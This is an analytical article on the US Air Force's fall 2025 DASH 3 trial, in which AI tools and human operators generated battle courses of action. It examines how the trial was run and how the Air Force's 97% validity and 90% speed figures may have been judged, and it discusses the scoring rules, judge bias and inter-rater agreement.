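# How the Air Force's fall 2025 DASH trial scored AI and human battle plans

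## What the trial was and what the Air Force reported

DASH 3 was a US Air Force experiment in planning battles with artificial intelligence, the third DASH of 2025. The name stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, and "decision advantage" is the Pentagon's term for deciding better and faster than an opponent. For two weeks in September, in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, software teams built AI tools that proposed plans for simulated battle problems, and military personnel from three countries wrote their own plans for the same kinds of problem.

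The Air Force published its result in January 2026 in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article by one of its public affairs writers. The Air Force rated 97% of the best AI tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", its label for a plan that passed, against 48% of the human plans. The article also reported that the machines' recommendations came "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". People typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the tools could produce them in under one.

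Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trial, gave the 97% and the 90% in a single sentence, which makes them easy to confuse. The 97% is a validity rate, the share of plans that passed, and the comparable human figure is 48%. The 90% is a saving of time, and the human figure to compare it with is 19 minutes. People who repeat these figures tend to leave out their qualifiers. The 97% applies to one tool out of seven, and the Air Force has not released validity rates for the other six. The 90% is an "up to" figure, so the average saving could be much smaller.

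First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the American participants, also told Henley that some of the AI's outputs "were about 80% solutions". Nguyen was calling the plans a good start that still needed work, not scoring them.

### Battle management and courses of action

Battle management means deciding during a battle which forces do what, where and when. In the Air Force, air battle managers do this work. They are officers or enlisted specialists, and official accounts usually call them "operators".

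An ambulance dispatcher does something similar when a storm has brought a tree down across the main road and someone has collapsed on the far side. At the start of the shift, the dispatcher's boss set two priorities: critical patients must reach a hospital within half an hour, and the north of the county must always have a vehicle. The military equivalent is commander's intent, a statement of what an operation must achieve, which every plan has to serve. The dispatcher then decides that ambulance 4 will take the longer river road, a fire crew will clear the tree so that the ambulance can return the short way, ambulance 7 will move north to cover the gap, and every vehicle will finish near a station with fuel. This sequence is a course of action, or COA. There could be several other COAs, such as waiting for the fire crew and going straight through, each with its own risks.

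Ohlund's military example, in Henley's article, is similar. A bomber may be able to attack from several directions. Each direction carries different dangers and requires different support, such as refueling aircraft, surveillance, a cyber operation, or something to suppress the enemy's air defenses. A plan has to combine these in the right order. Henley's other examples of "battle COAs" include moving aircraft to new bases, handling problems in the electromagnetic spectrum (radar, radio and jamming), and long-range "kill chains", the steps that lead from finding a target to striking it. Many such plans are multi-domain, meaning they involve more than one of air, land, sea, space and cyberspace.

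Before DASH, people did almost all of this work themselves, using software that only presented information to them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024). The request was the Air Force's first invitation to companies to automate the work.

### One decision out of 52

Before making a plan, the dispatcher decided that the call was a real emergency and that it needed an ambulance. The Air Force has tried to list the military counterparts of such decisions. It calls the list the Transformational Model, and the model determined what DASH 3 tested.

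Col. Jonathan Zall began developing it in 2022. According to Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Zall complained that people who call battle management an art tend to end the conversation there, just where engineers could contribute. An early public draft came with the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023), in which Zall's team objected that existing diagrams of command systems showed little or no structure inside battle management. The team wanted precise boundaries around each function and a quantitative way to compare how well different systems perform it. A trial that scores people and machines on a single decision follows naturally from that aim.

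The model now divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. They fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. (The 2023 draft had three, without battle analysis.) Battle management accounts for 13 of the 52, and each of the 13 feeds the next. Three of them matter here:

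1. "Perceive actionable entity" settles whether something that has turned up, say an unidentified ship, should become a target. Ohlund's team understands this more broadly than attack, since the right action might be to resupply the thing.
2. "Match effectors" picks the best available means of acting on it. An effector is whatever produces the effect, such as a missile or a jammer.
3. "Generate battle courses of action" builds the full plan around that choice.

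DASH 3 tested only the third. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to compete for a place, gives the official definition. The planner, human or machine, starts with an effect and an effector that someone has already matched. The planner works out what other effects must support the main one, then builds a "web of events" that gets the main effector to its goal and leaves every participant somewhere sensible afterward. The laboratory's 2024 notice adds that the web may hold several alternative paths, and that the planner should describe each path's usefulness to the mission, cost and risks. The boundary between this decision and matching effectors is slightly unclear, because the 2025 notice also describes the decision as ranking which units could achieve an effect, which sounds much more like matching.

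Generating courses of action is a small part of the work, even if the boundary of that part is somewhat unclear. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund called it "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". On the official definition, a 97% validity rate for courses of action doesn't measure how well the same tool would recognize a target or choose a weapon. The Air Force's longer-term idea is to have a microservice, a small program that does one job inside a larger system, for each decision in the model. The DASH 3 tools were early attempts at one of these, and Ohlund has said that none of them was ready for operational use.

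### Who ran the trial and who took part

The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team, part of Air Force Futures at Air Force headquarters, led DASH 3. The team's main job is to define what the service's future command-and-control software must be able to do, and it created the Transformational Model. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the DASH series was partly a test of whether companies could build working tools from the model.

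The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosted the event. The squadron, better known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis after Nellis Air Force Base outside Las Vegas, is the Air Force's main laboratory for experiments in command and control. It also analyzes the results of each sprint and passes them to Ohlund's team and other Air Force leaders, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, published after the second DASH. Ohlund commanded the squadron before becoming director of the cross-functional team in June 2025, according to his LinkedIn profile, as cited in Collins (2026), *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*.

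The Air Force Research Laboratory provided scientific support, particularly through its 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with machines. The laboratory issued the call for proposals, and its staff helped choose the companies. Dr. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist in the wing, leads the laboratory's DASH work. Henley lists the Space Force as a partner in DASH 3 but does not describe what it did. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* identifies Maj. Gen. Robert Claude as the Space Force's representative on the cross-functional team.

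Six of the seven teams that built tools came from companies, which the Air Force has not named. That may be because the sprints were meant to show "not that vendor A is better than vendor B" but that the process had improved, as Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who then commanded the 805th, had told DefenseScoop. The seventh team was the Air Force's own, with coders from the Shadow Operations Center and airmen from the cross-functional team, so the organizations that ran the trial and analyzed its results also had an entry in it. This is less worrying because their entry was not the one with the 97%. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund described the developer of the top tool as a company.

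The operators came from the US Air Force, the Royal Canadian Air Force and Britain's Royal Air Force. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the Canadian and British operators rotated through the same seats as the Americans, and that the group included officers and enlisted personnel, both junior and senior. None of the public accounts gives the number of operators.

### When it happened

Official photographs date DASH 3 to September 2025, and they are better evidence than SIGNAL Media's report, which dates it to December. Nesbitt's (2025) photograph in *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* shows a participant at the event on September 24, and other pictures from that day, reproduced in Henley's article, show Ohlund briefing the teams. September also fits the call for proposals, which closed on August 8. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, based partly on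 an interview with Frost, gives September too, but it is less reliable on dates because it puts the first DASH in June 2025, while official photographs show that event in April.

SIGNAL Media may have mistaken a release date for the event date when it put the trial in December, since the Air Force did not post Nesbitt's picture until December 18. It seems to have made a similar mistake with the second DASH, which it dates to September although DefenseScoop watched part of it in July. Alternatively, it may have confused the trial with Capstone 2025, a separate Shadow Operations Center event that Nellis Air Force Base reported on December 17.

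Several Air Force websites published Henley's article on January 5, 2026, more than three months after the photographs were taken. Henley still called the figures "initial results".

### The public record

All public information about the scores comes from that article and from what officials have told reporters since. The most useful addition is the Breaking Defense piece, for which Ohlund gave a follow-up interview within days. It describes the kinds of problems the teams faced and includes several of Ohlund's cautions about comparing the humans with the machines. The SIGNAL Media interviews with Ohlund and Finney give a better account of who took part. Frost's interview with the Dayton Daily News is valuable because Frost is a researcher on the project. Frost treated the 90% as an improvement in speed and mentioned the validity of the recommendations separately.

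Trade coverage adds very little, and some of it misstates the figures. Smith (2026), in *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*, covered the announcement a day after it appeared. ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) followed two weeks later and reprinted Ohlund's sentence with its qualifiers. The qualifiers were gone by June, when Collins, drawing on another outlet's report, wrote that "AI systems" made recommendations 90 percent faster than humans with 97 percent viability and tactical validity. That version applies the best tool's score to all the tools and presents the maximum speed advantage as typical. These articles all repeat the same announcement, so their agreement doesn't confirm the numbers.

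As of early December 2026, searches turn up no public technical report on DASH 3. A fuller analysis may well exist inside the government. When the research laboratory invited companies to its 2024 sprint on the same planning decision, it promised to share the results with the participants and with "internal (government) stakeholders". The 805th also briefs Air Force leaders after each DASH, which likewise suggests an internal analysis. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of a later DASH, Henley quotes Frost on that event's data but mentions no published study of either trial.

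## How the battle problems were built and run

Without a technical report, readers have to piece together the design of DASH 3 from interviews, calls for proposals and accounts of other DASH events. The interviews are fairly good on what the participants received and what kinds of problem they faced, but much weaker on how the two weeks ran. The other events are the best guide to that.

### The briefing package

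Humans and machines received the same documents to read before the experiment, "probably about 20 pages" in all, Ohlund told Breaking Defense. They included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of performance figures for missiles, jammers and other equipment, including their probabilities of defeating a given target.

A planner has to combine the two. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the commander wants at least a 90% chance of destroying a radar before the bombers arrive, and the spreadsheet gives one type of missile a 70% chance against it. With two missiles, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%, if the shots succeed or fail independently. So the plan needs two missiles, and whichever aircraft carries the second one can't do another job at the same time.

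Operators had to read the package of documents and then remember it or look things up, while developers could convert it beforehand into whatever form their software handled best, as the company behind the top tool did. Breaking Defense does not report how long the operators had with the package, or whether they could keep it open while they planned.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the cross-functional team also held several academic sessions for industry on the Transformational Model, its requirements and the outputs a tool should produce. Each company decided how to get from the inputs to those outputs. The Air Force Research Laboratory promised to distribute "experiment details" with its call for proposals that summer, so the companies probably knew the outline of the task a month or more before the trial.

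It is less clear whether they also had the data by then. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a report on the second DASH, companies said they struggled to convert data from various sources into one common form. One team suggested that the Air Force would get better tools if it released the data with its call for proposals. No official has said publicly whether it did so for DASH 3.

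The package probably also helped keep the tools accurate. Generative AI is less prone to hallucinations, meaning made-up or badly wrong outputs, when it has to base its answers on a defined set of facts that people have checked. Breaking Defense called this a well-attested technique.

### Unclassified stand-ins

Operators normally work on classified networks with real data about how weapons and sensors perform. New software can need months of security checks before anyone may connect it to those networks, and developers were still writing their tools during the two-week event. The organizers therefore used unclassified versions of the networks and data, with approximate performance figures.

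The problems' low classification let six companies take part and made it easier to invite the Canadians and the British. Finney, the host squadron's commander, told Henley that the low classification was meant to allow broad participation by allies.

The supplied data mainly disadvantaged the operators. Those who had spent years learning roughly what a real missile can do had to set that knowledge aside and plan with the figures they were given. The data were also new to the AI tools, as Breaking Defense pointed out, but the tools had less prior knowledge that conflicted with them.

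Because the trial used stand-in figures, a validity rate from DASH 3 may not carry over to plans that use real data. If the missile in the example above really has a 60% chance of success, two of them together have an 84% chance, and a plan that looked acceptable in the trial misses the commander's requirement. This doesn't undermine the comparison between people and machines, because both planned with the same figures. The Air Force has not released the stand-in figures or said how close they were to the real ones.

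### The problems

Breaking Defense reported four kinds of problem:

- planning an airstrike
- rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base
- gathering intelligence on an anomalous electromagnetic signal
- protecting a disabled Navy ship that is adrift

The first two are standard Air Force tasks and the other two are more obscure. The list may be incomplete, and the Air Force has not published the text of any problem.

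The drifting ship shows why such problems are multi-domain. A ship without power can't move out of range of enemy missiles, so other forces have to protect it until help arrives. Fighters overhead are the obvious choice for an air battle manager, but a nearby destroyer may have better missile defenses, a satellite could watch the approaches, and a jammer could hide the ship from enemy radar. A good plan might use several of these. The organizers had included such options in July's DASH 2 scenario, which contained Army missile-defense batteries, Navy guided-missile destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop.

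The Air Force had institutional reasons for this choice. The Advanced Battle Management System, the program behind the trial, is supposed to connect the Air Force with the Space Force and eventually join a network for all the services. Zall told DefenseScoop, in its coverage of DASH 2, that battle managers have to look beyond Air Force aircraft for solutions because the problems cross service boundaries.

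In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, which covers a 2026 trial, Ohlund said that air battle managers lack the authority to carry out space or cyber effects, but that their job, like any good staff officer's, includes preparing those options for the general who has it. This answers a possible objection that plans involving satellites or cyber operations test somebody else's job. An example from DASH 2 supports Ohlund's point. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, the RC-135 reconnaissance plane comes to mind automatically, although a space asset might do the work without putting the plane in danger.

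The problems may well resemble what a future headquarters has to solve, but they differed from what most of the operators did in their normal training. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the difference was intentional. Such problems are a sensible way to find out where software could help, though a poor measure of how good battle managers are at their usual work.

It is also unclear how the problems reached the participants. Officially, the planner started with an effect already matched to an effector, which sounds as if each problem was handed over ready-made. But one of the Air Force Research Laboratory's questions for DASH 3 was how many "decision opportunities" the teams would recognize or miss. That suggests that at least some problems arose from events in the simulation, and that a team could overlook one.

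### One hour, under pressure

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the operators had one hour to solve multi-domain problems. He could have meant an hour for each problem or an hour for a set of them. A set seems more likely, because the operators typically took 19 minutes per problem, well under an hour, and DASH 2 also put roughly 20 problems in a one-hour experiment. At the typical DASH 3 pace, a crew working on one problem at a time could finish about three in an hour.

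Time pressure was only one source of stress for the operators. Ohlund wanted a realistic working environment, in which they were "not just sitting there waiting to solve a problem", and described demanding a plan from them immediately. Breaking Defense does not explain what else the staff did to create stress. In DASH 2, much of the stress came from the workload. Ohlund said at the time that the scenario kept operators saturated, and Senior Airman Besner Carranza, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the work was difficult because so many taskings arrived at once. At a later DASH, in 2026, the rules of engagement (the limits on when and how forces may attack) changed while the operators were working, according to Henley. DASH 3 may have used a heavy workload, rule changes, or both.

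This pressure is a fair part of a battle management test, since real battles have it. But it affected only the people, because software doesn't experience stress and an hour is ample time for a tool that can produce a plan in under a minute.

### What a complete plan contains

According to Ohlund, the AI tools' plans took account of risk, fuel, time constraints, "force packaging" (choosing a mix of aircraft and other forces that can do the job together) and "geospatial routing" (working out where each of them goes). Ohlund was describing what the tools could do, so the judges may have required more than this.

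The aircraft whose home base is damaged are a good example of how these things interact. The details below are invented, but the parts of the answer follow the Research Laboratory's definition of the task.

Four fighters are in the air when an attack closes their runway. Each has 60 minutes of fuel. The nearest suitable airfield is 50 minutes away, and the fighters must keep 20 minutes of fuel in reserve, so each is 10 minutes short. Someone has already matched a tanker aircraft to the job of refueling them, and the planner has to build the rest of the plan.

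The tanker can meet the fighters along their route after 15 minutes. It refuels one fighter at a time and needs five minutes for each. The fourth fighter therefore starts refueling at minute 30, with 30 minutes of fuel left, which is 10 minutes above its reserve. If the tanker arrives 10 minutes late, the fourth fighter will have only its reserve left when it starts refueling.

The planner then works out the supporting effects. The tanker may need an escort, or a jammer to protect it from enemy radar. The new airfield needs parking space, fuel, weapons and mechanics, and a transport plane may have to bring some of them. How much of this is worthwhile depends on the commander's intent. A plan that lands the fighters safely at a base with no weapons may be fine if the commander only wants to save the aircraft, but it fails if the commander needs them in action again at dawn.

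Every aircraft also needs a suitable place to land. The tanker must have enough fuel left to get home after refueling other aircraft, and the transport plane needs an airfield that fighters haven't already filled.

Finally, a problem may have more than one solution. Suppose the tanker's direct route passes within range of an enemy missile battery. A longer route avoids the battery but brings the tanker to the fighters 10 minutes later, which uses up their entire margin. A complete answer gives both routes, so that a commander can choose whether to risk the tanker or the fighters.

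Completeness also covers the options a planner considers before settling on these. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024) reported on an earlier sprint about the same planning decision. Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the cross-functional team, said the team had asked whether a tool accounted for all the assets from start to finish, and for all the possible effectors. The worry was that the machine would ignore options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". By that standard, an answer to the fighter problem would be incomplete if the planner never considered an available second tanker, even if the plan worked.

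A plan with this many connected parts is hard to write down as a list. For DASH 3, the Research Laboratory suggested a hypergraph, a network diagram in which a link can join any number of points instead of just two. A single link could represent a refueling that involves a tanker, four fighters and a stretch of airspace. The laboratory expected the tools to generate more courses of action than people could analyze by hand, and thought a hypergraph might be the best way to present them. No official has described the format in which the tools or the operators submitted their plans.

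### Weather by announcement

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the staff used white carding. According to Henley, they announced weather effects, such as an airfield closure or a delay, which then became part of the scenario. In the fighter problem, for example, they might announce that a storm had closed the new airfield while the fighters were on their way. Unless the plan already included a second airfield, it would have to be redone with less fuel available.

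White carding can test whether a planner copes with a sudden change, but it is probably a weaker test of whether the planner understands weather. A headwind burns extra fuel gradually, and cloud can block one kind of sensor without affecting another. When an airfield closure is announced, the planner is given the weather's effect and doesn't have to work it out. This matters especially for the AI tools, because some of their mistakes in DASH 2 had involved weather.

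Officials have described the role of weather in DASH 3 differently. Finney told SIGNAL Media that including weather data was a key focus, and called weather a "dilemma" that the crew had to discuss and find a way around. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus, and that the team was committed to integrating weather data in future. Ohlund's account fits the rest of Henley's article better, but both could be partly true, since weather can be an important problem for the crew without being part of the simulation. Neither official explained how an announcement reached the AI tools. An operator can hear that an airfield has closed, but a tool needs someone to enter that fact or a data feed that contains it.

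### The two-week cycle

For what happened during the two weeks, the best general description comes from DefenseScoop, which reported on the series shortly before DASH 3. The usual cycle has three stages:

1. In a baseline run, operators go through the scenario with the tools they use at their home stations and no AI. The Air Force gets something to compare later results with, and the developers see where the operators need help.
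2. The developers write their software and try it in practice simulations. These resemble the baseline run but change some details, to show how the code handles a slightly different scenario or something unexpected.
3. Operators use the finished tools in a final set of runs.

The developers and operators work closely together during the second stage. DefenseScoop found that developers asked about codenames in a chat log and about things as basic as what each member of a battle management crew does. In DASH 2, developers often sat next to the operators during 45-minute practice simulations, and some went through the simulation themselves with instruction from airmen.

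The *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2025) planned at most six working days of software development for the first DASH, so "two weeks of coding" is a generous description. Monday, March 31 was for teaching and the first scenario run. Development took up the rest of that week and the following Monday and Tuesday, with an optional practice run on the second Monday. The final runs were scheduled from that Tuesday to Thursday. Cannon afterward called the result "a week's worth of coding".

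Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the final scenarios in DASH 1 were "similar but not identical" to the baseline. If the problems had been the same, operators could have remembered their earlier answers, and developers could have built tools that worked only on those problems. But one scenario may be easier than the other, and operators have more experience by the second run, with or without AI. Researchers often address this by giving half the participants the scenarios in the opposite order, but the Air Force has not reported doing so in any DASH.

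DASH 2 seems to have ended a little differently. According to The War Zone, human-only teams competed at the end against teams that had AI tools. This makes it harder to know where the human plans in DASH 3 came from, which the Air Force has not said. The operators had only just seen the material if the plans came from a baseline run on the first day, but may have had almost two weeks to get used to it if the plans came from a contest at the end.

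Only part of this cycle is documented for DASH 3. The operators produced plans without AI at some point, since Henley reports separate figures for human performance. Finney also told SIGNAL Media that the squadron sets a baseline in its experiments to measure new capabilities against. The practice simulations, the day-by-day schedule and the change of scenario before the final runs are documented only for earlier events. DASH 3 probably had them too, because the same team and squadron led all three events and Henley wrote after DASH 1 that its approach would guide future sprints.

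During DASH 3, Maj. Gen. Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that many of the DASH 2 companies were continuing. These companies had already seen how the Air Force builds a scenario and organizes its data. Nobody has reported whether any of the operators also returned.

### What the Air Force has not published

The Air Force has not released the number of problems, crews or runs in DASH 3. The closest guide is DASH 2's one-hour experiment, which had roughly 20 problems. The comparison is loose because DASH 2 operators only had to choose the best effector for each target, while those in DASH 3 had to build a whole plan around one.

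The Air Force has not named the people who wrote the DASH 3 scenarios. The Shadow Operations Center probably wrote them, since it wrote the DASH 1 scenario and its veteran operators designed those for the 2026 event that Henley covered. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a separate group of software developers helped run the experiment, which suggests some division between the organizers and the center's own competing team. The public record does not show whether the competing coders could see the problems in advance.

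## Who judged the plans, and by what test

The Air Force has not said who judged the DASH 3 plans or what rule they used. Breaking Defense wrote only that "the Air Force evaluated" them. Henley used the label "viable and tactically valid" without defining it or naming any judges. Ohlund and Finney didn't give either detail in their interviews with SIGNAL Media.

Henley mentions one group that read the machines' plans, the organizers, who monitored the tools' outputs throughout the experiment, partly to catch hallucinations. They must have known that they were reading machine output. They may also have scored the plans, but Henley doesn't say whether they did.

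### Who could have judged

Three organizations had suitable people on hand.

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which analyzes each sprint's results, has the most obvious tactical expertise. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, the veteran operators who wrote its scenarios for a 2026 DASH had more than 50 years of combined experience. People who write a battle problem usually have a good idea what a decent answer looks like, so they would be natural judges.

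The scientists are at the 711th Human Performance Wing, which collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Research psychologists normally do this kind of work, but it is different from judging whether a plan would work against an enemy. *Fight's On!* (2025), a newsletter from the Air Force Research Laboratory division that includes Frost's team, credits the team with supporting all three DASH events of 2025, but not with grading plans.

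The cross-functional team defined the task and told companies what outputs it expected, so it had the clearest idea of what a correct answer should contain.

Most likely, experienced operators judged the tactics and researchers compiled the numbers, but this is a guess based on who did what at other DASH events. In the official account of DASH 1, Henley says an "assessment team" compared the operators' speed and accuracy with and without the tools, but doesn't identify its members.

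Software may have done some of the judging. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output, so the Air Force must have checked a sample, used a program, or looked at each solution only briefly. Nobody has published the number of plans in DASH 3, but full courses of action take longer to read than a choice of weapon. A program could easily check fuel and distances but would have more trouble judging tactics.

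By 2026 the laboratory had software that assessed DASH runs as they happened. Henley quotes Ryan Hilliard, a researcher at the laboratory, on the "process execution metrics" that the software showed to companies and operators. These sound more like measures of how a run went than judgments of individual plans, and there is no public evidence that DASH 3 used the same software.

The Air Force may well have written down its scoring method. In March 2024 it added a report on an earlier experiment in matching effectors to its public request for information on the Transformational Model. That report was a controlled document, which the Air Force does not release to everyone. If a similar report exists for DASH 3, people allowed to read it could find answers to most of the questions in this section.

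### What the label probably means

"Viable and tactically valid" most naturally reads as two separate requirements. A viable plan is one the available forces could carry out. The aircraft have enough fuel and range, the timings work, and no two parts of the plan need the same tanker at once. A tactically valid plan is also a sensible way to fight. For example, a plan that sends bombers past an intact missile battery with no jamming may be viable but tactically very poor.

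This reading is an inference, but it fits Cannon's phrase for the options that a machine should not overlook, "physically possible and tactically sound".

The Transformational Model contains a similar distinction at an earlier step. In its notice for DASH 1, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote that "perceive actionable entity" determines which actions are possible, desirable and permissible. The first two resemble viability and tactical validity, but "permissible" has no obvious counterpart in the DASH 3 label. The judges may have counted any plan that broke the rules of engagement as tactically invalid, or they may not have checked for violations.

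But officials don't always keep the two parts separate. After DASH 2, Claude told The War Zone that some of the machines' plans weren't completely viable, and gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An aircraft could fly that mission and release that weapon, so one might call the plan possible but tactically poor, yet Claude treated it as a problem of viability. If a plan had to pass on both counts, as the "and" in the label suggests, the exact boundary between them doesn't affect the total much. The standard the judges set for each matters more.

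How completeness fit into the scoring is less clear. According to the DASH 1 notice, software would be assessed on decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, an account of one company's part in a DASH event, lists almost the same measures: speed, accuracy, completeness and operator confidence. If DASH 3 kept these measures, the published label could mean that a plan was both correct and complete. But the judges could also have scored completeness separately, in which case a plan with a piece missing might still count as valid.

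According to Breaking Defense, Ohlund said the operators had difficulty because the new information often overwhelmed them, and they forgot or misremembered it when they had to plan. This is the best clue to what the judges looked for, and it suggests that the judges compared plans with the figures in the briefing package. An operator who remembers a missile's chance of success as 90%, when the spreadsheet gives 70%, will send too few missiles. Anyone with the spreadsheet can find that mistake, so two judges will rarely disagree about it. If most of the failed plans failed in this way, the scores depend much less on the judges' taste, and it matters less that the judges' names weren't published.

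### The tests in joint doctrine

The US military already has a standard set of tests for courses of action. They appear in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, the manual that staffs from all the services use when they plan together. In the 2020 edition there are five:

- **Adequate:** the plan can accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.
- **Feasible:** the forces can do it with the time, space and resources they have.
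- **Acceptable:** the advantage gained justifies the cost and risk.
- **Distinguishable:** the plan differs enough from the other options to give the commander a real choice.
- **Complete:** it covers who will do what, where, when, how and why.

The manual calls these validity criteria, and a staff should reject any course of action that fails even one. The Air Force has published nothing to indicate that the DASH 3 plans passed all five, although a military reader who sees "valid" next to "course of action" could easily assume they did.

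"Viable" is close to "feasible". "Tactically valid" probably includes some of "adequate", because a plan that doesn't achieve the commander's aim is hard to call sound. The other three tests fit the label less well.

"Acceptable" is the most important of them. The doctrinal test weighs what commanders stand to gain from a plan against what they might lose, whereas in ordinary English the word just means good enough. Suppose a plan sends four bombers, with good jamming and escorts, to destroy a minor radar station. The aircraft have the fuel, the tactics are sound and the attack will probably succeed, but the planner expects to lose one bomber. A commander could reasonably reject this plan because the radar isn't worth a bomber and its crew.

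The organizers did care about this trade-off. Before DASH 3, Ohlund said the next experiment would use machines to "help illuminate risk, opportunity gain/loss, material gain/loss", according to the Department of War. But presenting risks to a commander is different from deciding whether they are worth taking. That decision is the commander's, so the judges had a defensible reason to leave it out. If they did, a plan could be "viable and tactically valid" even if no commander would approve it.

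"Distinguishable" applies to a set of plans, not a single plan. The two tools that generated the most solutions in DASH 2 averaged about 300 per problem, and many of those were presumably slight variations on one another. If a tool offers the same good plan ten times with trivial changes, a judge who scores each version separately will record ten successes, while a staff officer applying joint doctrine would count only one distinct option.

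There is a good argument for not using the doctrinal tests in DASH at all. Joint staffs typically use them for large operations planned over days or months, while an air battle manager may have minutes to plan. A lighter test may suit such quick planning better.

### How the rule changes the score

An invented example shows how much the judgment of a plan depends on the rule used. An attack destroys the fuel stores at an air base with eight fighters on the ground. The runway still works, and each fighter has enough fuel aboard to fly 600 miles. No tankers are available. The commander wants all eight to leave within three hours and at least six to be ready for combat the next morning.

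Three planners each submit a plan, and two judges score them. The strict judge passes a plan only if it meets the commander's intent exactly as written. The lenient judge also passes a plan with a gap that an experienced officer could fix in a few minutes.

| Plan | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** All eight fly 400 miles to a base with parking, fuel and weapons. A transport plane brings mechanics. | Pass | Pass |
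| **B.** Four fly to each of two bases within range. The planner sends mechanics and weapons to one base but forgets the other, so only four fighters will be ready by morning. A spare transport could fix this. | Fail | Pass |
| **C.** All eight fly to a well-equipped base 700 miles away. | Fail | Fail |
| **Validity rate** | **1 of 3 (33%)** | **2 of 3 (67%)** |

The lenient rule doubles the validity rate for the same plans. Both judges are reasonable. The strict judge asks whether a commander could approve the plan immediately, while the lenient judge asks whether it is a useful draft.

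Nguyen's "80% solutions" sound much like Plan B. They would pass under the lenient rule and fail under the strict one, and it isn't clear whether they passed in DASH 3. Claude's comments on DASH 2 suggest a fairly strict standard, since Claude described plans that needed only a little more work as not yet viable. But Claude was talking to a reporter about a different event and wasn't quoting official scores.

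The rule can also change the gap between people's and machines' scores. Suppose people and a tool each write 20 plans. Of the people's plans, 10 are flawless, 8 have a small omission and 2 are impossible. Of the tool's plans, 16 are flawless, 2 have a small omission and 2 are impossible. The people score 50% and the tool 80% under the strict rule, but both score 90% under the lenient one.

This worry is realistic for DASH 3, because people planning against the clock are likely to leave out small details. An operator may know that the fighters need mechanics but not have time to write it down, while a program can easily fill in every field. A rule that demands completeness would therefore penalize the operators more. That may be fair if an incomplete plan is dangerous in battle, but it would make the score a weaker measure of whose tactical ideas were better.

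The opposite could also have happened, making the human score too high. If the judges were operators themselves, they might have filled in gaps in a fellow operator's plan without noticing, while reading a machine's plan literally.

### What would make the scores convincing

Researchers have standard ways of dealing with these problems. The Air Force may have used some of them in DASH 3, but it hasn't reported doing so.

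#### Judges who don't know the source

Ideally, the judges would not know whether a person or a machine wrote each plan. This practice, called blind judging, guards against bias, which in DASH 3 could have favored either side. A judge who works for the program might hope that the tools do well. But Henley reports that many participants were skeptical of AI at the start, and a skeptical judge might look harder for mistakes in a machine's plan.

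Blind judging would have been tedious but not difficult. An operator's hurried plan probably differs from a program's in wording and level of detail, so someone would have had to put all the plans into a common template, remove the times and shuffle them. Afterward, the judges could have guessed the source of each plan to check whether the blinding had worked.

#### Several judges who mostly agree

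A single judge may be unusually harsh or misunderstand a problem. If two or more judges score the same plans separately, researchers can see how often they agree. Frequent disagreement is a sign that the scoring rule is vague or that the judges interpret it differently.

The raw rate of agreement can be misleading because judges sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two judges each pass 90% of plans and agree on 90% of them. If each had passed 90% of plans at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is 8 percentage points out of a possible 18, or 0.44, which is moderate agreement.

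The correction for chance agreement matters a lot when pass rates are very high. Two judges who each passed a random 97% of the best tool's plans would agree about 94% of the time. At the human plans' pass rate of 48%, they would agree about 50% of the time. The Air Force would therefore need to publish more than a raw agreement figure, and agreement on the human plans would be more informative than agreement on the tool's plans.

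Careless judging could not explain the whole gap, because random mistakes usually make a gap smaller. If the true validity rates are 80% and 40%, and a judge gets one plan in ten wrong regardless of who wrote it, the measured rates will average 74% and 42%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 32. To create a large gap where none existed, the judges would have to treat the two kinds of plan differently or apply a rule that suits one kind better. Blind judging and the wording of the rule therefore deserve more attention than the possibility of a few random mistakes.

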